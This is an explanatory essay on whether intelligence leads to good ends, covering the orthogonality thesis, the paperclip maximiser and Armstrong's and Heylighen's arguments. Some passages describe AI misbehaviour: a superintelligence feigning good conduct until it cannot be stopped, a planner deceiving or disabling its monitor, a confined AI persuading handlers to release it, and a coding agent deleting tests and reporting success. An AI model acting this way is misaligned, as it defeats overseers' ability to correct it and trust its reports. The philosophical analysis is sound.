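# Whether Greater Intelligence Leads to Good Ends

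## What do "intelligence" and "a good direction" mean here?

Philosophers have long asked whether becoming more intelligent leads a mind to put its power to good use. The question has become more practical with the prospect of superintelligence, a mind far better than the best humans in nearly every field of thought. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal. Other thinkers hold that understanding corrects goals, that growing intelligence changes goals without making them good, or that intelligence is itself the goal worth serving. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "intelligence", and some of those meanings already imply an answer.

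In drug design, for example, companies use software that proposes new molecules, scores them for their likely effects on the body, and penalises those likely to be toxic. While preparing a talk for an arms control conference, one such company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, reversed that last step so that the software rewarded toxicity. Within hours, it had generated 40,000 highly toxic molecules, including a nerve agent so lethal that a few salt-sized grains can kill a person, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Nobody made the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) concludes that redirecting the search took little more than a change of sign, and describes such methods as "indifferent to the sign of the objective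 they optimise". Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* similarly describes the physician's precepts and the poisoner's as "of equal value" as means to their ends.

### Intelligence as skill at reaching goals

There is no agreed definition of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, lists some seventy. Later that year, in *Universal Intelligence*, they looked for what the best-known definitions share. In these definitions, an individual pursues a goal in an environment without knowing in advance what it holds, and succeeds to a greater or lesser degree. Legg and Hutter summarize intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word in nearly the same instrumental sense in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), to mean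 skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

Bostrom's notion of intelligence is narrow, which he illustrates with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argues that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but observes that such a man could be an excellent planner, and so highly intelligent in the sense that matters for predicting what he will do.

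Legg and Hutter turned their summary into mathematics. In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. In one of their toy cases a player guesses, over and over, how many heads will come up when two coins fall. A right guess earns a dollar and a wrong one earns nothing. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. With biased coins an intelligent player notices the bias after some rounds and changes its guess. Nearly any game, test or task fits this form, and the agent's intelligence is a weighted sum over all of them:

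$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action given everything that has happened so far. An environment, $\mu$, is likewise a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The total, $\Upsilon$ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the agent's "universal intelligence".

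Since $E$ has infinitely many members, the sum cannot count them all equally. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 13 bits has an eighth of that. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The sum favours breadth, so IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which would earn very high reward at chess and little elsewhere, ranks below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. The formula is a definition rather than a usable test, because no program can compute $K$ exactly.

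It has critics. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Others make a more basic objection, denying that intelligence is a single quantity. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls them pluralists. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by tracking the distances and directions they have travelled. This suits featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest, where animals do better to steer by landmarks. A pluralist sees no sense in ranking one skill above the other. Oldenburg and colleagues also point out a problem with pluralism, which is that if every adaptation that works counts as intelligence, the word explains nothing. Even so, pluralism is a useful warning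 that claims of greater intelligence often need to specify the ability, especially when a conclusion about all abilities rests on evidence about one.

The feature of Legg and Hutter's formula that bears most on good ends is that the environment supplies the reward, and an agent's score rises with that reward, whatever it is for. Suppose two environments differ only in that one rewards finding molecules that cure and the other rewards finding molecules that kill. The shortest programs that describe them could be equally long, in which case the formula gives both environments the same weight. An agent that refused the second task would then lose roughly as much as an agent that was incompetent at the first. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that "What the goal is, is not specified". They also grant that their set-up is a simplification, since the universe contains no reward signal and humans interpret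 what happens to them through something internal, such as pain. A more accurate model would place a separate goal system between the agent and the world, but they include it in the environment for convenience. They don't put it inside the agent because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs.

Legg and Hutter built their formula without a way to judge goals, so it is not evidence that intelligent minds are indifferent to good and bad.

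### General intelligence, cleverness and wisdom

A wider notion of intelligence includes some ability to judge goals. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides it into ten equally weighted components taken from a theory of human cognitive abilities. In the broad sense, general intelligence covers everything human minds can do, including reasoning about ethics and about one's own goals. A mind with general intelligence can therefore ask whether its goal is worth pursuing, though it may not act on the answer.

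An argument can easily switch between general and instrumental intelligence partway through. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say the standard case for AI catastrophe does this. They argue that the claim that machines will surpass humans needs general intelligence, while the claim that such machines could have any goal needs only instrumental intelligence, so the two claims cannot serve as premises of one argument. They still accept that a merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

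Wisdom is a third thing people may have in mind. Philosophers widely treat it as an especially important human excellence, but they disagree about how it relates to the others. The Stoics held that wisdom is virtue, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* notes, whereas Confucius counted it as one virtue among several. The most useful treatment here is Aristotle's, in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He defines cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set oneself. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, but if the goal is bad, it is "mere smartness" or, in another English translation, "ruthless". Aristotle allows that a clever bad man will get what he set out to get by calculation, and so will in that sense have deliberated correctly, even though what he has got himself is a great evil.

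For Aristotle, practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a true view of what is best. He thinks only a good person has that view, because wickedness distorts it, and he concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good. Practical wisdom also takes experience of particular cases, which is why young people can excel at geometry and still lack it. Being fully good in turn requires practical wisdom. Children and animals may have a natural tendency towards justice or courage, but without reason these traits do harm, just as a strong body stumbles badly when it moves without sight.

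If "intelligence" means practical wisdom, it goes with good ends by definition, but that doesn't help us predict what a powerful planner would do. If it means cleverness, whether it leads to good ends is an open question.

Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, draws a similar line for AI systems, though he disclaims any talk of virtue. He uses "intelligence" for optimising within a given goal and "wisdom" for questioning whether that goal should be optimised at all. Before a system acts, Chang wants it to state how far ahead and for whom it counts consequences, and which losses would be irreversible. In one of his examples, a coding agent told to clean up a software project's repository deletes the tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. In another, a patient with back pain keeps taking painkillers while the underlying injury gets worse.

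Chang anticipates the obvious objection that wisdom is just more intelligence. On this view, a smart enough agent would look further ahead and take account of other people because doing so helps it get what it wants. The painkiller example seems to support this objection rather than answer it. The patient presumably wants a healthy back, and dulling the pain is a poor way to get one, so better planning alone would correct his mistake.

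Chang's example of a machine told to maximise paperclips supports his side better, since no improvement in its planning gives it a reason to drop the goal. But here he relies on the orthogonality thesis, which is the claim in dispute. He also concedes that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom is not sharp.

### Ends, means, and the means that serve most ends

A woman saves money to visit her sister. Her sister's company is a final goal, which she wants for its own sake, and the money is an instrumental goal, which she wants because it helps her reach something else. If her sister moves in next door, she can stop saving without losing anything she cared about. Instrumental intelligence constantly corrects instrumental goals like this one as new information comes in. The larger dispute is about whether it also corrects final goals.

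Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. Bostrom explains it with the example of tax returns. Most adults file one, though they want quite different things from life, because failing to file brings trouble that would get in the way of nearly all of those things. His list of shared means includes staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. An agent doesn't need an inner urge to seek any of these, just as people file tax returns without feeling a drive to do so.

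The claim holds for a wide range of goals and situations, but not all. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence, and thinking uses resources. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its brain. Rivals may also already hold the resources an agent would otherwise seek. And we can know that an agent will seek resources without knowing how it will do so.

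Convergence matters here because the means an agent uses can hurt people even when its goal has nothing to do with them. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It would bear nobody any ill will, but in many situations it would have reason to take all the matter and energy it could get and to remove anything that might interfere.

### What counts as a good direction

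In this report, a mind moves in a good direction to the extent that it has regard for the interests of others. This means that it treats harm to them as a reason against an action and benefit to them as a reason for it, and does so for their sake. The definition leaves open, among other things, how much weight others should have against oneself, which creatures count, and whether some acts are wrong however much good they do. It also doesn't assume that there are moral facts. People who disagree about all of these questions can still agree that searching for a cure shows more regard for others than searching for a nerve agent.

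The words "for their sake" exclude the common kind of good behaviour that is only a means to another goal. Bostrom grants that someone might make promoting human welfare the pi-calculator's best strategy. It would then behave very well, but only until it expected to get more decimals by destroying the human species. The standard also leaves out other qualities that people associate with a developed mind, such as scientific curiosity, humility and a taste for refined culture. Bostrom lists these alongside benevolent concern, but a mind could have all three and still treat people as raw material.

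This standard could be wrong. If there are moral truths, a much wiser mind might discover that goodness is something other than regard for others, and the standard would then wrongly count that mind as bad. But treating whatever such a mind concluded as correct would again make intelligence good by definition, leaving nothing to investigate.

### Guarantee, likelihood and possibility

The claim that intelligence leads to good ends can mean that intelligence guarantees them, makes them more likely, or makes them possible. Medical training illustrates the differences. It does not guarantee that a doctor will heal, since a trained doctor can also poison. It may make healing more likely, if most people who train want to heal or come to want it. Without it, hardly anyone could remove a tumour, even if they wanted to help.

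A single highly intelligent mind with no regard for others would refute the claim that intelligence guarantees good ends. If the claim is that such a mind could not exist, a coherent description of one already counts against it. These counterexamples don't refute the claim that intelligence makes good ends more likely. Testing that claim requires comparing many minds, and the answer may differ between minds shaped by evolution and upbringing and minds built by engineers.

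The claim about possibility is the easiest to defend. A mind has to understand that others have interests before it can care about them, and it needs some skill at prediction to serve those interests without harming them by accident. Aristotle made the second point by comparison with a strong body that lacks sight. The claim is also the weakest of the claims, because the same understanding helps a mind that means to exploit people.

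Bostrom's conclusion contains three claims that need different support. He warns against assuming that a superintelligence will necessarily share the values people associate with wisdom, so he denies that intelligence guarantees good ends. He allows that deliberate effort might produce a superintelligence that values human welfare. He adds that one whose only final goal is calculating pi is probably easier to build, which is a judgement about engineering that could be false even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

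## Can any level of intelligence be combined with any goal?

Bostrom argues that, with a few exceptions, any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because he pictures a graph with two "orthogonal axes", meaning axes at right angles, one for intelligence and the other for final goals. Nearly every point on it represents an agent that could exist, including a brilliant one that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in its instrumental sense, which is why Müller and Cannon object when people use the thesis in arguments about general intelligence.

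Bostrom thinks the idea that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal seems odd because the minds we know best are human, and human minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, yet someone comparing their brains might be unable to tell whose was whose. Even an alien would probably share some of our motives, since evolution would have led it to care about food, injury and offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

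The exceptions to the idea that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal are fairly minor. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives, or the processing power to let them guide its decisions. An intelligent mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. None of these exceptions depends on whether a goal is good or bad.

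The thesis gets some support from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, but Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. He gives three ways this could happen. A mind might have beliefs that motivate it to behave well, but also a standing desire strong enough to override them. It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. Or it might be so alien that it has nothing that works like our beliefs and desires, yet still steer the world towards some outcome. Any one of these would be enough, so a critic who argues that some beliefs motivate by themselves has to rule out all three.

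### The paperclip maximiser

The standard illustration of the thesis is older than the thesis itself. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) described a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has this goal because well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing its goal system. It resists every attempt to change the goal and turns first the whole Earth, then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

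LessWrong's *Squiggle maximizer formerly paperclip maximizer*, a reference page on an online forum about rationality and AI, explains the steps. The machine improves its own intelligence because a smarter machine will make more paperclips. It uses the added intelligence to improve itself further and to invent better manufacturing methods. It never revises its goal, since a machine with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. People die because the machine, like the one calculating pi, takes the resources they need.

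To many people this looks more like stupidity than intelligence. LessWrong grants that it would be stupid for a human to give up life, love and variety for paperclips, but the machine sacrifices nothing because none of those three is among its goals. The machine also needn't misunderstand its instructions. A superintelligence could work out exactly what its programmers had meant and how they would react if they discovered the mistake, and use that knowledge to behave well until nobody could stop it.

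Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who used the paperclip example on a mailing list in 2003, has since said that he intended a different lesson. In Bostrom's version, the programmers give the machine the wrong goal. In Yudkowsky's, they try to give it one goal, but its internal processes produce another that looks arbitrary to us, such as filling the universe with tiny molecular squiggles. More careful instructions might prevent the first kind of accident but not the second, so the difference matters to engineers. It matters less to the orthogonality thesis, which concerns whether such a machine could exist, not how it got its goal.

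Paperclips make a good example because hardly anyone has feelings about them, but a worthier goal can be just as deadly if it is the only one. A machine whose only goal was to eliminate cancer could succeed by killing every human. The thesis also allows for machines whose goal is to serve humanity, as Bostrom acknowledges.

### One search, two goals

A planner could keep all its skill while its goal changes. Suppose, for example, that a program controls the gates of a dam above a town. Its world model (its picture of how things work and what is likely to happen) gives a 70% chance of light rain tonight and a 30% chance of heavy rain. It also predicts how many homes will flood under each of three plans.

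| Plan | Homes flooded in light rain | Homes flooded in heavy rain | Expected number flooded | Score for the protective goal | Score for the destructive goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release water slowly now | 0 | 20 | 6 | −6 | 6 |
| Wait for the morning forecast | 0 | 100 | 30 | −30 | 30 |
| Fill the reservoir, then open every gate | 150 | 400 | 225 | −225 | 225 |

The program chooses by a single rule:

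$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s} P(s)\, U\big(n(a,s)\big)$$

Here $a$ is a plan, $s$ is the weather, $P(s)$ is the probability of that weather, and $n(a,s)$ is the number of homes that flood. The utility function $U$ gives each outcome a score. The rule picks the plan with the highest average score, weighted by probability. If $U(n) = -n$, fewer flooded homes score better, and the program releases water slowly. If $U(n) = n$, the program fills the reservoir and opens every gate. The world model and the search are the same in both cases, much as they were when the drug designers reversed the penalty for toxicity.

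Suppose the program then learns that debris has blocked the river, so that a slow release would flood 60 homes in any weather, while its other predictions stay the same. The protective version switches to waiting for the forecast, and the destructive version keeps its plan. The new information helps the protective version choose a better way to pursue its goal, but it doesn't give either version a reason to adopt the other's goal.

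*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) points out that maximising expected utility is a rule about means, compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. But the dam program makes the case for orthogonality look easier than it is, because its goal is stored separately and can be changed by editing a minus sign. That proves little about a mind whose knowledge and desires developed together.

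### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, tried to cover the harder cases in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He first concedes that the thesis "taken literally, is false". An agent that wants to be much less efficient is unlikely to become or remain intelligent. An agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is, or five planets' worth of material to write it down, can't function either. Armstrong therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not cripplingly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He doesn't argue separately for less intelligent agents, since one can always make an agent stupider.

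Armstrong starts with ideal agents. He describes AIXI, a mathematical design by Marcus Hutter, as the best agent possible in theory. AIXI chooses the actions that bring the most reward across all the environments it might be in. The design works with any reward signal, so AIXI would pursue any measurable goal that was tied to a reward. No computer can run AIXI, and versions that could run in principle need enormous amounts of computing power.

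Armstrong then extends the argument to agents that could exist in our world by imagining an AIXI-like being given the job of designing one. With its vast resources, it would find the most effective practical agent for its goal. That agent could exist even though its designer could not. Anyone who denies this has to say that, for some goal, a designer with unlimited intelligence and time would fail, a human society would fail after a million years of well-funded work, and no training or evolution could ever produce such an agent. Armstrong adds that they would also have to say that a rich society determined to achieve the goal would be unable to, which he thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature.

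The thought experiment is suggestive but doesn't prove the thesis. Even a perfect designer can only find the best possible design, and if wanting paperclips crippled a mind, that design would be a poor one. Still, anyone who denies the thesis has to explain what the obstacle could be. The point about society is more persuasive, since people who badly needed paperclips could clearly organise themselves to make a great many. But they would presumably want paperclips as a means, and the thesis is about final goals.

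Armstrong argues that if engineers can build human-level AI at all, they can probably give it any goal that some human has had. Those goals already vary widely, since humans have included saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and crowds who enjoyed public executions. Engineers could widen the range by rewarding ever more extreme versions of a motive, by introducing random errors and then restoring any ability the errors removed, or by building an agent whose only aim is to frustrate another agent.

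Threats widen the range of goals an intelligent agent can be made to pursue. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task and is no less able because of the gun. Armstrong suggests combining the victim and the gunman in one machine. It would have a capable planner, whose main goal is its own survival, and a simple monitor that checks whether, say, the number of paperclips is rising and punishes or erases the planner if it isn't. The machine as a whole would then pursue paperclips. This seems feasible with a planner of human ability, but a much cleverer one might find a way to deceive or disable the monitor.

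Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable when applied to superintelligence. People would build a superintelligence through some process, perhaps by having AI systems improve themselves, and that process might be unable to produce one with certain goals. He distinguishes two views that would contradict the thesis. "Incompleteness" is the view that no superintelligence we design could have certain large categories of goals. "Convergence" is the view that every superintelligence would end up with one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range found among humans today.

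Armstrong argues against convergence by pointing out that designers who want a machine to have a certain goal will do everything they can to keep it on that goal. For convergence to hold, they would have to fail every time, even if they knew about it and took precautions. He also thinks the view is appealing because of how it is worded. The claim that all rational beings would share a morality sounds plausible, but it sounds ridiculous when restated as a claim that all highly efficient algorithms would perform the same task. He repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He admits that his argument works less well against incompleteness, because some types of goal might be impossible for such a machine to have.

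His most interesting argument concerns Oracles, superintelligences that accurately answer questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. Suppose engineers connect an Oracle to a human-level AI that wants paperclips. The AI asks what each of its options would lead to and chooses the one that yields the most paperclips. The combined system is a superintelligence that pursues paperclips. Someone who denies that a superintelligence could have this goal must therefore hold that nobody could build an Oracle. But any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions, so they must also think that only minds with certain goals can have this general skill.

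Someone who denies the thesis can reply that an Oracle might understand what its questioner intended and refuse to help. This reply works only if good values come with the Oracle's predictive skill and cannot be removed from it, which is the point in dispute.

Armstrong closes with a list of what someone must believe in order to deny the thesis:

- For some goal, an agent that has it can build a superintelligence but cannot build one that shares the goal, even though a superintelligence with that goal could exist.
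- The goal cannot arise by accident either, and mistakes do not much widen the range of goals that machines end up with.
- Nobody can build an Oracle or a general-purpose planner, or put a superintelligence's planning ability to another use.
- A superintelligence will always be able to trick its overseers, however careful they are.
- People can build a program that does certain things if they leave it running afterwards, but not one that does the same things if they then switch it off.
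- An AI will always come to care about the real world for its own sake.
- No trick that anyone could think of would constrain a superintelligence's goals.

The item about switching off refers to a trick in which a moral AI agrees to serve a bad end for a day in return for a large reward later. Its owners turn it off before the reward is due, then make the same offer to a fresh copy. The item about the real world refers to an AI that cares only about events inside a game. Its owners could offer it favours in the game in exchange for advice about the real world.

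The list is less damaging than it looks, because a denier could comfortably accept the item about overseers. Armstrong says that the argument from overseers fails for an AI clever enough to trick or seduce any group of humans, and Bostrom had suggested in 2003 that even a confined superintelligence might talk its handlers into releasing it. The items about Oracles and about designers who always fail are much harder to accept.

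### Where the argument separates goals from planning

Several of Armstrong's steps assume that engineers can build planning and goals as separate parts. AIXI receives its reward through a channel that accepts any signal. The gunman machine has one part that plans and another that checks the result, and the Oracle predicts while something else chooses. Armstrong recognises the problem when he discusses agents with a separate utility function, and says the thesis would be "trivially true" for them. He sets them aside because neural networks and human beings don't have that structure, but he then assumes the separation again in the gunman and Oracle examples.

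His argument from the variety of human motives doesn't depend on it. Human knowledge and desires are thoroughly mixed, yet capable people have wanted very different things. But this argument covers only goals that humans have had, or goals close enough to those for training to make up the difference.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that large language models cannot be divided into intelligence and goals. These systems write by predicting a plausible continuation of the text so far. Most authors describe and recommend conduct that their readers would accept, so a model learns facts and values from the same text and by the same process. Heylighen imagines asking a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production. The model would suggest machinery and materials. It would not suggest feeding people into the factory, even if it had discovered a way to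 turn living tissue into paperclips, because nothing it had learned would make that a plausible next step.

Even if this is right about language models, the thesis would survive if another kind of system could have the missing goals. Heylighen also makes an argument that would apply to any design. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take $10{,}000^{500}$ forms, or 1 followed by 2,000 zeros. No computer could score them all against a goal. Real minds cope by ignoring almost every possibility, and Heylighen thinks they use a large collection of values to decide what to ignore. A machine that served one rigid goal would lack this guidance. If it tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider an endless list that includes hurricanes, termites, rust, software bugs and nesting birds.

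Heylighen's argument shows that an intelligent agent needs rules of thumb, but they don't have to be moral. A chess program can have winning as its only goal and still ignore most lines of play, because practice has shown which moves tend to lead to a win. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn that termites seldom matter to a steel factory. Heylighen defines values broadly, as systematic preferences, so the word covers both a sense of what is relevant and a sense of what is right, but planning requires only the first. His argument is stronger as a point about where AI systems get their rules of thumb. If engineers can obtain good ones only from human writing, human moral preferences may come with them.

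### Weak and strong orthogonality

So far the claim has been that a mind with a strange goal could exist, but such a mind might still be clumsy or unusually hard to build. Yudkowsky separates these issues in the Arbital article *Orthogonality Thesis*. He imagines aliens who credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and we would still grow food in the meantime.

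The weak form of the orthogonality thesis is that, since people could work out how to make paperclips if they were paid to, some possible agent would do so simply because it wants paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and that the only difficulty it faces is that of the goal itself. The strong form does not imply that an agent could achieve impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even.

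Suppose one superintelligence makes paperclips for pay and another wants them for their own sake. If the second could keep its goal only by having a blind spot that stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and the blind spot also made it worse at planning than the first, the strong form would be false, though the weak form could still be true. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses these labels differently. There, "strong" means that a level of intelligence and a goal are compatible in every environment, and "weak" means that they are compatible in at least one.

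One argument for the weak form rests on the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible minds, and a claim that none of them wants paperclips has that many chances to be false. A sceptic can reply that some of those minds must also believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and that we would expect them to be feeble. Arbital's article accepts that the argument from numbers proves very little by itself. But wrong arithmetic would spoil a mind's predictions about bridges, orbits and bank balances, while a preference for paperclips need not spoil any.

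The strong form is more doubtful. In the discussion below the article, Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objects to Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in the thesis, calling it "way too high". He accepts that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal, but says we can infer little from this about efficiency. Systems that want only to spread their own influence might have an advantage, because other systems would have to spend effort stopping their internal processes from multiplying for their own sake. If a system naturally optimises its own sensory signals, making it care about the outside world might also take extra effort. A complicated goal might take more work to apply throughout a large mind than a simple one.

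None of these possibilities favours good goals. Christiano thinks human values are more likely to be disadvantaged than the goal of making paperclips, and that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news. The damage might be small. In his toy model, two projects race to take over the world, and luck typically raises or lowers a project's productivity by a factor of two. A 5% handicap then cuts a project's chance of winning from 50% to about 48%. The loss grows with more competitors, or over a long race in which luck evens out.

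### Possible and likely

The most common complaint about the orthogonality thesis is that its defenders show that a superintelligence could have terrible goals, then claim that it probably would. The name adds to the confusion, since statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated. So does Armstrong's statement that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. This could mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that all of them are about equally likely, but his arguments concern only which combinations are impossible.

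Someone could reject every item on Armstrong's list and still expect nearly all superintelligences to be kind. They might think, for instance, that almost everyone who builds AI wants it to be kind, and that kindness will be fairly easy to instil.

Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which compares the choices of language models with those of machines in science fiction, finds that the models agree closely with humans and treats this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. The result is evidence about what current methods produce, but it cannot show that a badly behaved model is impossible. *SciFi-Benchmark* also takes the thesis to imply a machine that fails to recognise what its makers intended, but the paperclip maximiser could know what they intended and not care.

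Defenders reply that the thesis was meant only to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Armstrong writes that it matters to AI designers mainly as a warning of this. In a note to an online version of *General purpose intelligence*, he says the paper will have succeeded if people who assume that a smart enough AI would find the right morality have to argue for that assumption. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. Tarsney treats the difficulty of giving AI the goals we want as a separate premise in the case for catastrophe, and is unsure whether it is true. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) likewise grants that the possibility of a paperclip maximiser is no reason to expect one, and gives separate arguments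 for expecting danger.

The reply is fair to the thesis, but it also shows that the thesis can settle little. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps in the case for dangerous AI he rejected, Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but remained unconvinced by the wider case. The thesis has more force against someone who expects a superintelligence to be safe because it will be so intelligent, since that person needs another reason to expect safety.

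Any reasons to expect an AI to have some goals rather than others would have to come from how people build it. An AI project uses particular methods to try to give its system a narrow range of goals, and may succeed or fail. Bostrom suggests that we could predict a superintelligence's goals from what its designers want, if we knew they were competent, or from a human brain, if engineers had copied one to make it. He thinks simple goals are easier to build in, but Heylighen expects systems that learn from human writing to absorb human values as they learn. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with both views.

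## Would a mind that knew what is right do it?

Many people who doubt the orthogonality thesis think that goals, like beliefs, can be mistaken, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would notice the mistake. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, an essay on an online forum, lays this out as a step-by-step argument. In condensed form it goes:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone wants or believes. (Philosophers call this view moral realism.)
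2. More intelligent minds tend to discover more truths, including moral ones.
3. Believing that an act is wrong gives a mind a good reason, and a motive, not to do it.
4. More intelligent minds therefore tend to behave better, and a superintelligence would probably be moral.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion may not follow, because the premises only describe tendencies. A reader made this complaint below the essay, and some arithmetic supports it. Suppose that in a large group of minds, intelligence and true moral beliefs have a correlation of 0.5, on the usual scale from −1 to 1. Suppose that true moral beliefs and good conduct also have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation between intelligence and good conduct could then be anywhere in this range:

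$$0.5 \times 0.5 \pm \sqrt{(1 - 0.5^2)(1 - 0.5^2)} = 0.25 \pm 0.75$$

That is, the correlation between intelligence and good behaviour could be anything from −0.5 to 1. It would be negative if, for example, intelligence helped minds to find moral truths but helped them even more to get away with ignoring those truths. If the two correlations are equal, each has to be above about 0.71 to guarantee that more intelligent minds behave better on average. The argument therefore works only if intelligence strongly improves moral knowledge and moral knowledge strongly improves behaviour.

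### Socrates, Hume and Kant

Socrates thought that moral knowledge was enough to make someone behave well, and that nobody does wrong willingly. In Plato's *Protagoras*, he rejects the popular idea that pleasure, fear or anger can drag knowledge about like a slave. He argues that people who choose badly have misjudged the size of the pleasures at stake. A close pleasure looks larger than a distant one, just as nearby objects do, and someone who could correct for distance would always choose the better option.

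In the *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that wrongdoing is a kind of ignorance, a failure to measure pleasures and pains correctly. If this is right, greater intelligence seems like a remedy, but only for mistakes about the chooser's own pleasures and pains, since those are the ones he measures. Someone who measured them perfectly would do what was best for himself, and would treat others well only if that was good for him. Socrates thought it was, and in the *Gorgias* he argues that doing an injustice is worse for a person than suffering one. Without that further claim, a perfect measurer could still be a tyrant if tyranny benefited him.

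Aristotle objected that people plainly do things they know they shouldn't. He compared their knowledge at such moments to that of a drunk who recites the verses of the philosopher Empedocles without taking them in. A machine might never have this weakness. The greater danger is a mind that has no wish to do right, which Aristotle's comparison does not address.

David Hume thought that knowledge alone could never make someone want to do what is right. "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions", he wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) explains this as the view that learning about the world may show you how to satisfy your desires but shouldn't change them. A reader pointed out that this is too simple, since someone who wants to drink a glass of gin will stop wanting to on learning that it is gasoline.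 Hume gives a similar example of a man who longs for a fruit until he learns that it tastes bad. He thought reason could correct a desire only when it rests on a mistake about the facts or about how to get something. He said that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched would not be going against reason, and nor would one who chose his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease.

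Hume thought that moral judgements move people to act. He used this to argue that reason alone cannot discover them, because reason alone moves nobody. His argument shows that three claims many people find plausible cannot all be true: that moral judgements are beliefs about facts, that they motivate by themselves, and that beliefs never motivate by themselves. Someone who expects a superintelligence to be moral because of what it knows has to reject the third.

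Immanuel Kant rejected orthogonality, although the opening of his *Groundwork* could pass for a defence of it. He writes there that only a good will is good without qualification. Intelligence, wit and judgement can do great harm in a person whose will is bad, and a scoundrel's coolness makes him more dangerous. But Kant also thought that practical reason, the kind we use in deciding what to do, yields by itself a moral law that we must act only on principles we could will everyone to follow. Suppose someone borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, and his own plan would fail. He can work this out regardless of what he wants.

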